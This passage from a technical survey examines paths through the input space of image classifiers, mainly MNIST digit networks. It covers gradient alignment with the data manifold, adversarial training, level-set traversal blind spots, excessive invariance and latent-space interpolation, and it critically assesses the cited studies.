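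A simpler explanation is that the response directions stay nearly at right angles to the static along the whole walk, even if they turn at every border and together cover far more than nine dimensions. This would explain both the successful and the failed walks. It would also be a real finding about the network, though a weaker one than the existence of a data leaf.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

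Most of the experiments needed are cheap on a network this small:

- *Loops across borders.* Start at a digit, cross a border, move along a new response direction, cross back, and undo the movement. If the leaves join up, the loop can close. If they do not, it leaves a gap in the kernel directions. For almost all weights there should be some gap, so the useful result is its size compared with the loop.
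- *Walks without drift.* Repeat the original walks with exact stops at the borders. If clean digits no longer reach each other, numerical error helped to join them in the original experiments.
- *Matched and mismatched noise.* Add one static pattern to both digits, then repeat with two different patterns of equal strength. If the amount of noise identifies a leaf, both kinds of walk should succeed. If the network simply ignores static, only the walks with matching patterns should.
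- *Static in the response directions.* Collect the response directions from every frame of a successful walk and measure how much of a random static pattern lies in their span. A small share would support the idea that the network ignores static. A large share would mean that the noisy walks failed for some other reason, such as the greedy search.
- *Untrained networks and shuffled labels.* Run the same walks on a network with random weights, and on one that has memorised randomly assigned labels. Tron and Fioresi included a random network in their comparison of eigenvalues, but not in a comparison of paths. For each network, walk from one fixed digit to several hundred others and count how many walks end within one step of the target. Similar success rates would mean that the connections do not depend on what the classifier has learned about digits.

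## Checking whether the classifier's gradients follow the data

A horizontal path moves only in response directions, so it stays near real digits only if those directions run along the data manifold. Grementieri and Fioresi think they do, and treat the response directions as tangent to a surface that contains the digits and the kernel directions as noise. They inferred this from finished paths, but one can also test it at a single image by comparing the classifier's gradient with an estimate of the manifold's tangent space.

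### Splitting a gradient into two parts

The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which a small step stays close to the manifold, such as a little more slant. Any gradient g is the sum of a part g_T in the tangent space and a part g_⊥ at right angles to it. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure alignment as

fraction in tangent space = ‖g_T‖ / ‖g‖

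The fraction is 1 for a gradient that lies entirely along the manifold and 0 for one perpendicular to it. For a k-dimensional manifold in d dimensions, a random direction has a fraction of about √(k/d), so only higher values indicate that the gradient follows the data.

Since nobody knows the true manifold of digits, Bordt and colleagues made a dataset with a known one. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST and used its decoder, which turns random codes into new images, to generate a dataset they call MNIST32. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and comes from a code of ten numbers, so the images lie on a ten-dimensional surface. The derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to those ten numbers span the surface's tangent space at each image. A random vector would have a fraction of about √(10/1024), or 0.1, of its length in that space. The results apply to real digits only as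 far as the decoder's images resemble them.

These measurements also don't directly describe horizontal paths. Bordt and colleagues use the gradient of the predicted class's logit, but response directions come from differences between logit gradients. Algorithm 1 also steps along a projection rather than a gradient. Grementieri and Fioresi do not report the tangent fraction of each step, which would be the most relevant number.

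### Weights that the data leave unconstrained

Ordinary training can leave a large orthogonal part because the training images carry no information about directions in which they never vary. For example, a linear classifier for two-pixel images has the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the second pixel is blank in every image, like the corner pixels in MNIST, the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, so the only tangent direction is (1, 0).

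With the usual logistic loss, each training image changes weight i in proportion to (p − y)xᵢ, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1. The second pixel is always zero, so its weight never changes. If the weights start at (0.1, 0.5) and training raises w₁ to 2, the final input gradient is (2, 0.5), and its tangent fraction is 2/√4.25, or 0.97.

One unused pixel does little harm, but the harm grows with the number of unused pixels. With 64 of them, each weighted 0.5, the orthogonal part has length 4 and the fraction falls to 2/√20, or 0.45. Accuracy on images with blank corners is the same in both cases, so the problem cannot be detected from accuracy on a test set of such images. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can remove it. Multiplying by 0.999 at each of 5,000 steps reduces a weight of 0.5 to about 0.003.

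Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the data lie in a flat subspace with ℓ dimensions orthogonal to it, and that only the first layer trains. Every update to a hidden unit's weights is then a combination of training images, so the part of the weights orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value. If r of the m hidden units are on, the orthogonal part of the gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least

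√(rℓ / (2md))

The 153 directions in which MNIST varies most capture 95 percent of its variance. If the images lay entirely within those 153 dimensions and half the units were on, the bound would be about 0.45. Melamed and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, a small step orthogonal to the data flips the answer and the same direction works for every image.

Smaller initial weights reduce the orthogonal part in proportion. In an experiment on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, shrinking the first layer's initial weights moved the decision boundary farther away in the orthogonal directions but hardly changed its distance within the subspace. The theorem does not cover Grementieri and Fioresi's convolutional network, because that network applies the same filters at every position and no pixel has its own first-layer weights.

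Real digits vary at least slightly in most directions, but that may be too little to fully train the classifier's weights in all of them. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) argues that gradient descent learns so slowly in directions of low variance that in practice training ends before the weights there reach their best values.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a more general result by Srinivas and Fleuret, that one can change an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adding the same function to all ten logits has this effect because softmax cancels the function, but the response directions stay the same. Changing a single class's weight on an unused pixel is more harmful because it also changes the response directions, while leaving the output on every real image the same.

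### How much of the gradient follows the digits

Bordt and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to more than 99 percent test accuracy on MNIST32. The first column of numbers below gives the random baseline and the mean fractions they measured. The other two columns follow from the first by Pythagoras' theorem.

| Direction | Fraction in tangent space | Share of squared length | Distance off the surface per unit step |
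|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 | 1% | 0.995 |
| Gradient, ordinary training | 0.31 | 10% | 0.95 |
| Gradient × image, ordinary training | 0.40 | 16% | 0.92 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% | 0.73 |

The ordinary network's gradient is three times as aligned with the surface as a random direction is, but a step along it still goes mostly off the surface. Multiplying the gradient by the image removes its values at blank pixels. This raises the aligned fraction only to 0.40, so sensitivity to blank pixels probably accounts for a minor share of the orthogonal part.

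Only the small tangent part makes sense to people. For one image of a 3, it was negative where extra ink would complete an 8, while the orthogonal part consisted of scattered spots. In 600 comparisons, participants judged the tangent part more structured 580 times and never chose the orthogonal part.

Alignment is at the random level before training, rises quickly in the early steps, and then declines as the network fits the labels more closely. Grementieri and Fioresi's partly trained network may therefore have better-aligned gradients than a fully trained one, although after ten passes through the data it could already be past the peak. High accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment. Bordt and colleagues construct a problem in which a classifier makes no test errors, but its gradient is tangent to the data at about half of the images and orthogonal to it at the rest.

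Larger images seem to make alignment harder. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits to 256 × 256 pixels, the fraction fell even though the underlying surface had the same ten dimensions. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) found fractions of about 0.15 and 0.18 for two ordinary face classifiers, barely above random. Rewarding alignment during training raised the fraction for one classifier from 0.175 to 0.406, but its test accuracy fell from 96.5 to 91.8 percent.

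*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) shows that alignment is equivalent to a kind of robustness. A small random change u alters the output by about g·u, so on average the orthogonal part of u accounts for a fraction ‖g_⊥‖²/‖g‖² of the squared change. This fraction equals 1 minus the square of the tangent fraction, and is 0.90 and 0.54 for the two MNIST32 networks. One can thus estimate alignment by adding noise separately in the tangent and orthogonal directions and comparing how much the output changes.

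They ran such a test on CIFAR-10. With changes of a fixed size, networks with little or no robust training responded more to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. To first order, this would mean that the alignment of these networks' gradients with the manifold is below the random baseline, whereas Bordt and colleagues found alignment above it on their version of CIFAR-10. The two experiments used different networks, images and sizes of change, so they don't settle how well the gradients of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks align.

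### Why adversarial training makes gradients interpretable

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the version within a distance ε that most increases the classifier's loss, and trains the classifier to label that version correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradients looked like noise in ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features in adversarially trained ones. Researchers call the latter perceptually aligned gradients.

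The linear classifier shows one reason. The most damaging change of length ε shifts the score by ε‖w‖, so the loss now depends on every weight, including those on unused pixels. With 64 unused pixels, ‖w‖ is 4.47. Setting their weights to zero lowers it to 2 without changing the score of any real image. Shrinking w₁ would also make the classifier more robust, but it would weaken the only signal that separates the classes, so training removes the orthogonal part first.

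Srinivas and colleagues make the same argument for deep networks, though they acknowledge having no rigorous proof. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods that penalise sensitivity to small changes. As they strengthened the penalty, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which point towards more probable images. The similarity was greatest at intermediate penalty strengths, so making a classifier more robust does not always make its gradients more readable.

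An ideal classifier, one that knows the true distribution of each digit, would also have meaningful gradients. By Bayes' rule, its gradient for the class 8 is

∇log p(8|x) = ∇log p(x|8) − ∇log p(x)

Following the gradient makes the image more typical of an 8 relative to digits in general. Srinivas and colleagues prove that such gradients lie along the part of the data manifold that carries information about the class. To test whether trained networks behave similarly, they added a distracting letter "A" to MNIST images. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

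A robust classifier's gradients may not point towards other digits. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study classifiers whose logit gradients at each training image are all multiples of that image. They prove that, under certain constraints, these classifiers are as robust as possible at the training images. But a step along any of these gradients only brightens or fades the digit. In networks trained on a subset of MNIST, this pattern weakened as Walker and colleagues added more altered copies of the training images, so it probably matters most when data are scarce.

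### Following robust gradients into another class

Tsipras and colleagues tested what happens to digits when gradient steps push them out of their class. They used pixel values from 0 to 1 and trained an MNIST classifier to withstand changes of length up to 1.5. Its accuracy was 99.24 percent, compared with 99.31 percent for an ordinary classifier. Under attacks of that size, its accuracy was 88.6 percent, compared with 56.4 percent for the ordinary classifier.

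They then changed test images by a length of up to 4, in repeated steps that raised the loss for the correct class. The results looked like noisy copies of the original digit with the ordinary classifier, but often looked like a different digit with the robust one. A length of 4 is sometimes enough to change an image's true class, since Risse and colleagues found MNIST images of different classes only 3.03 apart.

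This procedure stays close to a horizontal path, like other attacks that limit ordinary pixel distance. The same kind of movement can therefore produce either noise or a readable digit, depending on how the classifier was trained.

Tsipras and colleagues produced the frames in between by straight interpolation from each original to its altered version. The transitions looked smooth and plausible, unlike the double exposures between two unrelated test digits. This is probably because the altered image keeps most of the original's strokes, so the blend only fades a few strokes in or out. Tsipras and colleagues showed only example pictures and did not test how people read them.

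Methods other than adversarial training can also produce such results on digits. Tsipras and colleagues cite Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised large input gradients and found that images altered to fool the classifier resembled the target class. Tsipras and colleagues also cite Goodfellow's observation that this happens on MNIST with ordinarily trained radial basis function networks, whose units respond to an input's distance from stored points.

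In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) chose the target class themselves and followed the gradients of robust classifiers to change natural images, turning horses into zebras and apples into oranges. They also generated ImageNet pictures from blurry random starting images. The generated images scored 259 on the Inception Score, which is higher when classifications are confident and varied, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. On FID, where lower is better, they scored 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score overstates their method's performance, because images optimised for one classifier tend to score highly on others.

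They also warn that a classifier trained on too simple a task may learn too little for this to work. One of their horse-and-zebra classifiers relied on the background, so following its gradients did not give a meaningful translation. MNIST has no backgrounds, but a classifier trained only to separate 0s from 1s could take a similar shortcut by relying on ink at the centre of the frame. Steps towards 0 might then just erase the centre of a 1.

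The result also depends on the starting image. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed a CIFAR-10 classifier's gradients until it gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. By the same measure, real images of one class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, images from the more robust ones tended to vary in fewer dimensions, but even the most robust network's images varied in far more than real images did. Only the few classes with the fewest dimensions showed signs of matching human perception. Following a robust classifier's gradients is therefore more likely to produce a readable image from a real digit than from noise. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*,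 Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) avoid starting from noise by using robust features to measure paths between images from a generative model.

### Which networks fit which reading

The claim that response directions are tangent to the data has weak support for ordinarily trained networks. Their gradients on MNIST32 are clearly related to the digits, but about 90 percent of the gradients' squared length is orthogonal to the data surface. This is consistent with the ambiguous frames that Grementieri and Fioresi found between digits. The claim has better support for adversarially trained networks, but slightly more than half of the squared length is still orthogonal.

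In both kinds of network, most kernel directions may well add noise, but some lead to other valid images of the same digit. A digit classifier has at most nine response directions, so if the data manifold has k dimensions, at least k − 9 independent tangent directions are kernel directions. Ong and colleagues estimate 13 to 31 dimensions per digit, which gives at least 4 to 22 such directions, depending on the digit. These presumably include changes in slant or stroke thickness that leave a 3 looking like a 3.

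Grementieri and Fioresi ran their walks only on ordinarily trained networks. Repeating the walks on an adversarially trained ReLU network, and recording the tangent fraction of every step, would show whether better-aligned gradients make the frames between two chosen digits readable. Adversarial training would not restore the single data leaf, because leaves also fail to match at the borders of linear regions in robust ReLU networks.

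## Building paths on which the classifier's answer stays fixed

A path can also move towards a target image without changing the classifier's answer. Each step leaves out the direction that would change the answer and keeps everything else, whereas Algorithm 1 keeps only the response directions. Grementieri and Fioresi's kernel walk did this with a random direction and ended at an image that looked like static. When the target is a real image, the walk can end at a near copy of it that the classifier still assigns to the starting image's class.

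### Level Set Traversal

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Level Set Traversal, an algorithm that keeps the probability of the starting image's class nearly constant. To first order, this probability changes only along its gradient, so in the 784-dimensional pixel space of MNIST, a level set has 783 dimensions wherever the gradient is not zero. A horizontal path, by contrast, can move in at most nine independent directions at each point.

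Let a be the starting image, b the target, x the current frame, and g the gradient at x of the log-probability of a's class. Each step has four parts:

1. Take the remaining difference b − x and subtract its component along g, which gives u = (b − x) − [g·(b − x)/‖g‖²] g.
2. Add 0.01u to the frame.
3. Add a small correction along g, which raises the probability of a's class. It changes no pixel by more than 0.002, about half of one grey level.
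4. Run the classifier. If the probability of a's class is more than 0.2 below its value at a, discard the new frame and stop.

Part 3 is necessary because level sets curve, so a step along the tangent plane usually ends slightly off the level set. The correction serves as the retraction that Algorithm 1 lacks, except that it always raises the confidence instead of restoring its exact value. The frames therefore stay in a region of high confidence but not strictly on one level set. Balasubramanian and colleagues also smooth the corrections by averaging them over successive steps.

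The numbers above are the ImageNet settings, with at most 400 steps. If the gradient were unrelated to the difference between two digits, part 1 would remove on average 1/784 of the difference's squared length. Each step would then reduce the remaining distance by almost 1 percent, leaving 90 percent of the original distance after ten steps and 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 1.8 percent, after 400. This fits Balasubramanian and colleagues' report that the algorithm typically needs 200 to 400 steps, and that after ten the image still looks different from the target.

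### Why removing one direction costs so little

A linear classifier shows how close such a path can get to its target. Suppose there are two classes, the log-odds of the first class are w·x plus a constant, and w has length 5. Image a has log-odds of 4, so the first class has a probability of 0.98. Image b has log-odds of −4 and is 10 away from a.

The log-odds of a and b differ by 8, so the part of b − a along w has length 8/5 = 1.6. The level set through a is a hyperplane, and the walk ends at the point on it closest to b. That point is only 1.6 away from b, but its log-odds are still 4. The straight line from a to this point also stays in the hyperplane, so the classifier gives every blend on it a probability of 0.98.

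Deep networks are not linear, so such a line could leave the region of high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues use a counting argument to explain how it could stay inside for ReLU networks. A line that crosses n linear regions has a different gradient in each, and typically d − n dimensions remain that are orthogonal to all of these gradients, where d is the number of coordinates in the image. This can't be the whole explanation for small images. In two of the three CIFAR-10 networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur tested, a line crossed more linear regions on average than the images have coordinates, so the count would leave no orthogonal dimensions. Level Set Traversal still works on CIFAR-10, so the gradients along a path probably have much more in common than the argument assumes.

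### Near copies of the target with the wrong label

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the algorithm from about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five random targets from other classes. They call the resulting images blind spots. In one example, the algorithm turned a picture of a goose into what looks like a Scottish terrier, while a ResNet-50 kept classifying it as a goose with high confidence.

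They measured the difference between each blind spot and its target with LPIPS, a distance between a trained network's features for two images. It is meant to track how different the images look to people, and zero means no difference. They then measured the classifier's confidence in the starting class along the straight line from the starting image to each blind spot, and at 66 blends across the triangle whose corners are the starting image and two of its blind spots.

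| Network | LPIPS distance to target | Confidence at start | Mean confidence on lines | Mean confidence over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary training | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

(DeiT-S is a vision transformer. A random classifier would have a confidence of 0.001.)

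The high confidence on the straight lines is the more surprising result, because the algorithm tests only the images along its own route, which may bend. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the result as a star, with straight limbs of high confidence running from the starting image to a near copy of almost any other image. If a line is extended past the blind spot, confidence drops quickly in these networks, whereas it would stay the same in a linear classifier.

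Ordinary adversarial images do not have this property. Balasubramanian and colleagues attacked photographs so that a ResNet-50 assigned each one the class of a second photograph, and then drew a straight line from each attacked photograph to the second one. The median confidence in that class was high at both ends but close to zero in between. So a small change that flips the label is not enough to produce a limb of the star.

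In the ordinary ResNet, 51 percent of the blends in a triangle had a confidence within 0.1 of the starting image's. Widening the margin to 0.3 raised this only to 54 percent, so the confidence is usually either high or much lower. The low-confidence blends probably lie towards the side that joins the two blind spots. In the adversarially trained ResNet, 79 percent of the blends were within 0.1, so the region of high confidence fills most of the triangle. However, this network's blind spots differ more from their targets and sometimes contain faint traces of the starting image. The transformers do not clearly show the same pattern, because adversarial training lowered both their confidence on the starting image and their mean confidence over the triangles.

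On CIFAR-10, an ordinary WideResNet had an LPIPS distance of 0.001, a mean confidence of 0.985 on the lines and 0.857 over the triangles.

### The frames in between are still double exposures

A blind spot is almost identical to its target, so the straight lines to the two images are also almost identical. They differ by a pattern that grows in proportion to t and remains faint even at the end. The frames of Level Set Traversal should look much the same, because each step moves almost directly toward the target. If each step covers 1 percent of the remaining difference, the walk is about halfway after 69 steps.

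Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test MNIST, but by the same reasoning, the middle frames of a path from a 3 to an 8 would show a faint 3 over a faint 8. The last frame would show a readable 8, perhaps with visible marks, since it tends to take larger changes to flip a digit classifier's answer. The classifier would label every frame a 3 with high confidence. On the ordinary straight line, its answer would have to change somewhere, so the faint pattern changes the classifier's output greatly while barely changing the images.

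The classifier's high confidence is therefore no evidence that a person would read a frame as the same digit. The classifier labels double exposures confidently, but people often can't read them. The final frame is readable and close to a real image, but a person would see a different digit from the one the classifier reports. Asking people only whether they see a digit would miss this second failure, so they need to be asked which digit they see.

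### Turning one digit into another with every logit fixed

Level Set Traversal fixes one probability and lets the other nine vary. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) turn MNIST digits into other digits while keeping all ten logits exactly the same.

They use an invertible classifier, a network F that turns an image of d pixels into d numbers without losing any information. Its first ten outputs are the logits. The others, which they call nuisance variables, have no effect on the answer. Because F has an inverse, any combination of logits and nuisance variables can be turned back into an image. Writing s for the logits and n for the nuisance variables, a path from digit a towards digit b is

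x(t) = F⁻¹(s(a), (1−t) n(a) + t n(b))

The logits equal those of a at every t. At t = 1, the image also has b's nuisance variables, and on MNIST it looks like b. Jacobsen and colleagues found that they could turn almost any digit into any class this way. Their network is about as accurate as common ones, so low accuracy cannot explain the result. They obtained similar results on ImageNet, including with an ordinary ResNet-152, for which they used gradients to match the logits approximately.

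If the logits are constant along a path, the path's direction at every frame is orthogonal to all the logit gradients, so it is a kernel direction. Moving in a random kernel direction adds static to the image, but following the right sequence of kernel directions can turn one readable digit into another.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to identify the class but not for using all of it. In their ordinary MNIST network, a second classifier given only the nuisance variables, which don't affect the network's answer, identified digits better than the logits did.

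Their remedy trains the network so that this second classifier fails. On MNIST, the same paths then changed only the style of a digit. In another test, they added to each training image a single pixel whose position revealed the class, and removed it at test time. An ordinary ResNet had an error of 74 percent. The invertible network had an error of 57 percent with ordinary training and 35 percent with the new loss, so the remedy reduced the reliance on the extra pixel but did not end it.

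Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to give the same answer within a fixed distance of each image were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite an MNIST example from Tramèr and colleagues, in which a classifier was proven to answer correctly on 87 percent of images and to keep those answers if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. Changes within that limit lowered its agreement with people to 60 percent.

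A change of 0.4 can fade a full stroke to 0.6 and raise blank background to 0.4, which is enough to make some digits resemble others. The guarantee then requires the classifier to keep its answer even where people would change theirs. The training that made the gradients of Tsipras and colleagues' classifier more readable has this drawback, though its severity depends on the size of the changes used in training.

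### Equivalence classes and walks of zero length

In *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022), Benfenati and Marta use differential geometry to study paths on which a network's output stays fixed. They measure a path's length by how much the output changes along it, so these paths have zero length, however much the picture changes. Two images belong to the same equivalence class if a path of zero length joins them.

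This equivalence is stricter than lying in the same level set, because the whole output has to match and a path has to exist. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2021) gives a linear example with three inputs and two outputs, x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and 3x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃. A step along (8, 1, −5) changes neither output, so each equivalence class is a straight line in that direction. For a classifier with a softmax output, the directions of zero length are exactly the kernel directions.

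Their algorithm SiMEC computes these directions at the current frame, takes a small step along one of them and repeats. A companion, SiMExp, steps along the other directions in order to change the output. Neither has a target image. Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, applied both to an MNIST network with 98 percent accuracy, taking 1,000 random steps with a step size of 0.0001:

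- SiMEC walks from a 0 and from a 5 kept the original class at 99.78 and 99.64 percent.
- A SiMExp walk from a 4 began at 99.70 percent "4" and ended at 70.5 percent "9", with a picture that resembles a 9. The final probability for 4 is given as 29.7 percent, so the two figures add up to slightly more than 100 and one must be wrong.

The SiMEC results are weak evidence of invariance. If each step was 0.0001 long, the whole walk was at most 0.1 long, far less than the distance between even the closest MNIST images of different classes. The steps may have been longer, since the SiMExp walk visibly changed the image with the same settings. Without the distance between the first and last frames, it is unclear how much of the equivalence class the walk covered.

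Benfenati and Marta also give the equivalence classes of an MNIST classifier 774 dimensions, subtracting ten from 784. There are only nine response directions, which agrees with the rank they give in part II, so the correct number is 775.

For ReLU networks, they confine each equivalence class to one linear region and propose stopping a walk when the gradients jump. However, a path can cross between regions while the output stays fixed. In the three-input network from earlier sections, with logits (x₁ + relu(x₂ + x₃), x₂, 0), the path from (0, −1, 0) to (0, −1, 1) and on to (−1, −1, 2) keeps the logits at (0, −1, 0) throughout. The path bends at the border where the unit switches on, and the pieces on the two sides meet there because the logits are continuous. Drift on a fixed-answer path is also easier to detect than a change of leaf, because we can compare each frame's probabilities with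 those of the first.

*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to transformers, including one that classifies MNIST digits. The walk changes the network's internal codes for chosen patches of the image, so each frame has to be decoded into pixels to be viewed. The paper's default step for SiMEC is 1/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix used to measure length. This step would be risky in pixel space because, at a typical MNIST digit in Tron and Fioresi's network, λ is probably so small that a single step would be longer than the diagonal of the cube of possible images.

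### Paths between two images of the same class

If both endpoints belong to the same class, keeping the answer fixed seems a more natural requirement. The question is then whether all the images that a classifier labels "puma" form one connected region or many separate islands. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, test this with a recursive search:

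1. Take the midpoint of the straight line between the two images.
2. If the classifier gives it another class, apply the smallest change that restores the original one.
3. Sample the two straight segments that join the endpoints through this point. If every sample has the right class, stop.
4. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on each segment.

They ran the search on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds. Each pair joined a real photograph to another photograph with the same predicted class, to a photograph of something else adversarially changed to get that class, or to random noise changed in the same way. The search found a path every time. A narrow stretch of another class could still lie between two sampled points on a path, and an exact method such as ExactLine could rule this out for ReLU networks.

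The paths were nearly straight. A random blend of two photographs with the same predicted class kept that class about 80 percent of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not. The regions are therefore connected but not convex. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, the later version of the paper, one of the pictured lines crosses the regions of four other classes.

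Fawzi and colleagues also found a likely reason why straight lines do so well. In a CIFAR-10 network, they identified 200 directions in which the border between classes curves most and the classifier is most sensitive. Random noise had 25 percent of its length in these directions and adversarial changes had 64 percent, but the difference between two random images had only 10 percent. A straight line between two images therefore mostly avoids these directions.

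*On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (Gu and Borovykh, 2023) uses the nudged elastic band, a method from chemistry for finding the easiest route between two states. It starts with points along the straight line and moves them to lower the classifier's loss, while a spring force keeps them roughly evenly spaced. For 19 of 25 same-class pairs from CIFAR-10, the classifier's answer stayed fixed along the straight line, and for the other six it stayed fixed along a curved path. With only 25 pairs, this result would not be unusual even if up to about 11 percent of all pairs were unconnected. The misclassified images on the straight lines did not look very different from the correctly classified images that replaced them on the curved paths.

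*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) tests whether a closed loop of images within a class can be filled in with a surface of images that all have the same label. If every loop can be filled in this way, the region has no holes like the one in a ring. Dense checks of two such surfaces for the transformer Swin-T found the right label at 8,444 of 8,450 points. The six exceptions were in patches that the construction had accepted only because they were very small.

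### Connections in untrained networks

In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, presented at ICLR in 2025, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) find similar paths and ask whether training is responsible for them. They start from two images that the classifier assigns to the same class with almost no loss, where the loss is −log p and p is the probability the classifier gives that class. Among the blends on the straight line between the images, they find the one with the highest loss. They reduce its loss by gradient descent, moving only at right angles to the line, and then join the two images through the improved blend. With GoogLeNet on ImageNet, one such bend typically kept the loss below 0.001, or the probability above 0.999, apart from small bumps that further rounds can remove. In their example, the largest change to any pixel was 1 to 5 percent of the largest pixel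 value.

The height of the barrier on the straight line depends on the endpoints. Across 5,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, the median peak loss was 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.17. But many of these photographs already had a substantial loss, and the median rise above the worse endpoint was only 0.47. When one of the images was adversarial, the median rise was 5.30, which agrees with the drop that Balasubramanian and colleagues saw on such lines. Vrabel and colleagues could still find a path around the barrier, but it needed more bends. They also used the difference to detect adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, their method detected the sophisticated Carlini–Wagner attack with 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 86.8 percent for the best alternative, but it did worse than every alternative on the simple gradient-sign attack.

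On their conference poster, Vrabel and colleagues report such paths in several kinds of network, including vision transformers. They also found one in a ResNet-18 with random weights. An untrained network doesn't assign natural images to meaningful classes, so they optimised noise into two patterns that the network confidently assigned to the same class. After two rounds of the procedure, a path of four straight segments joined the two patterns, with a loss below 0.001 throughout.

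They propose that high dimension alone makes such connections likely, by analogy with percolation, the study of when open cells in a grid link up into long chains. If the input space is divided into cubes so small that the output barely changes within each one, a path with a fixed answer needs a chain of neighbouring cubes with nearly the same output. A square in two dimensions has four neighbours, while a cube in 784 dimensions has 1,568. If each neighbour matched with a probability of 1 percent, the square would have on average 0.04 matching neighbours and the cube about 16, so chains in high dimensions would rarely reach a dead end.

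Vrabel and colleagues present this as a conjecture and sketch a proof. The sketch treats the cubes' outputs as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic because a network gives similar outputs for nearby inputs. They expect this similarity to make connections more likely.

If they are right, the existence of a path with a fixed answer is weak evidence of what a classifier has learned about digits. The simplicity of the path might be better evidence, since paths between photographs in trained networks usually needed fewer bends than paths between noise patterns in the untrained one. But the images and the architecture also differed in that comparison. Running the same search on one MNIST network before and after training, with optimised patterns as endpoints both times, would isolate the effect of training.

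Low-loss paths in trained networks can also connect images that no person would group together. Using GoogLeNet, Vrabel and colleagues joined two synthetic images of the class "golf ball", one partly resembling a real object and the other with no recognisable content. A path with a single bend kept the loss close to zero throughout.

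## Interpolating with a generative model or a metric learned from the data

A generative model can draw digits, while a classifier can only steer a path with its gradients. The generative model learns to turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image that resembles its training data. Blending the codes of a 3 and an 8 and decoding each blend often gives images with whole strokes, whereas blending the pixels gives two faint digits on top of each other.

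### Encode, blend, decode

Latent interpolation starts by finding codes z_a and z_b for which the generator g produces images close to a and b. It then blends the codes and decodes every blend:

x(t) = g((1−t)z_a + t z_b)

The way to find the codes depends on the type of generator.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder together with the decoder g. One part of the training loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and another pulls the codes of the training images towards a standard normal distribution. This packs the codes together around the origin, so points between two codes tend to have other images' codes nearby.

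A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a second network trained to distinguish the generator's output from real images. It has no encoder, so placing a real digit in its latent space requires inversion, for example using gradient descent to search for the code whose image is closest to the digit. Zaher and colleagues instead trained encoders for already trained GANs.

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Its code for an image is a noisy version of that image with the same number of coordinates. DDIM, a deterministic variant, can run in reverse to find this code. Saito and Matsubara (2025) interpolate between these codes in *Be Tangential to Manifold*.

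None of these methods reproduces the original images exactly, so the path joins g(z_a) and g(z_b) instead of a and b. For example, in the bachelor's thesis *Latent Space Interpolation in the Variational Autoencoder*, Hitzemann (2026) trained a VAE on MNIST with codes of only two numbers. The codes of different digits overlapped, and one 5 was no longer clearly a 5 after encoding and decoding. A path from that 5 to a 9 would therefore not start at a clear 5.

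### What the generator's surface guarantees

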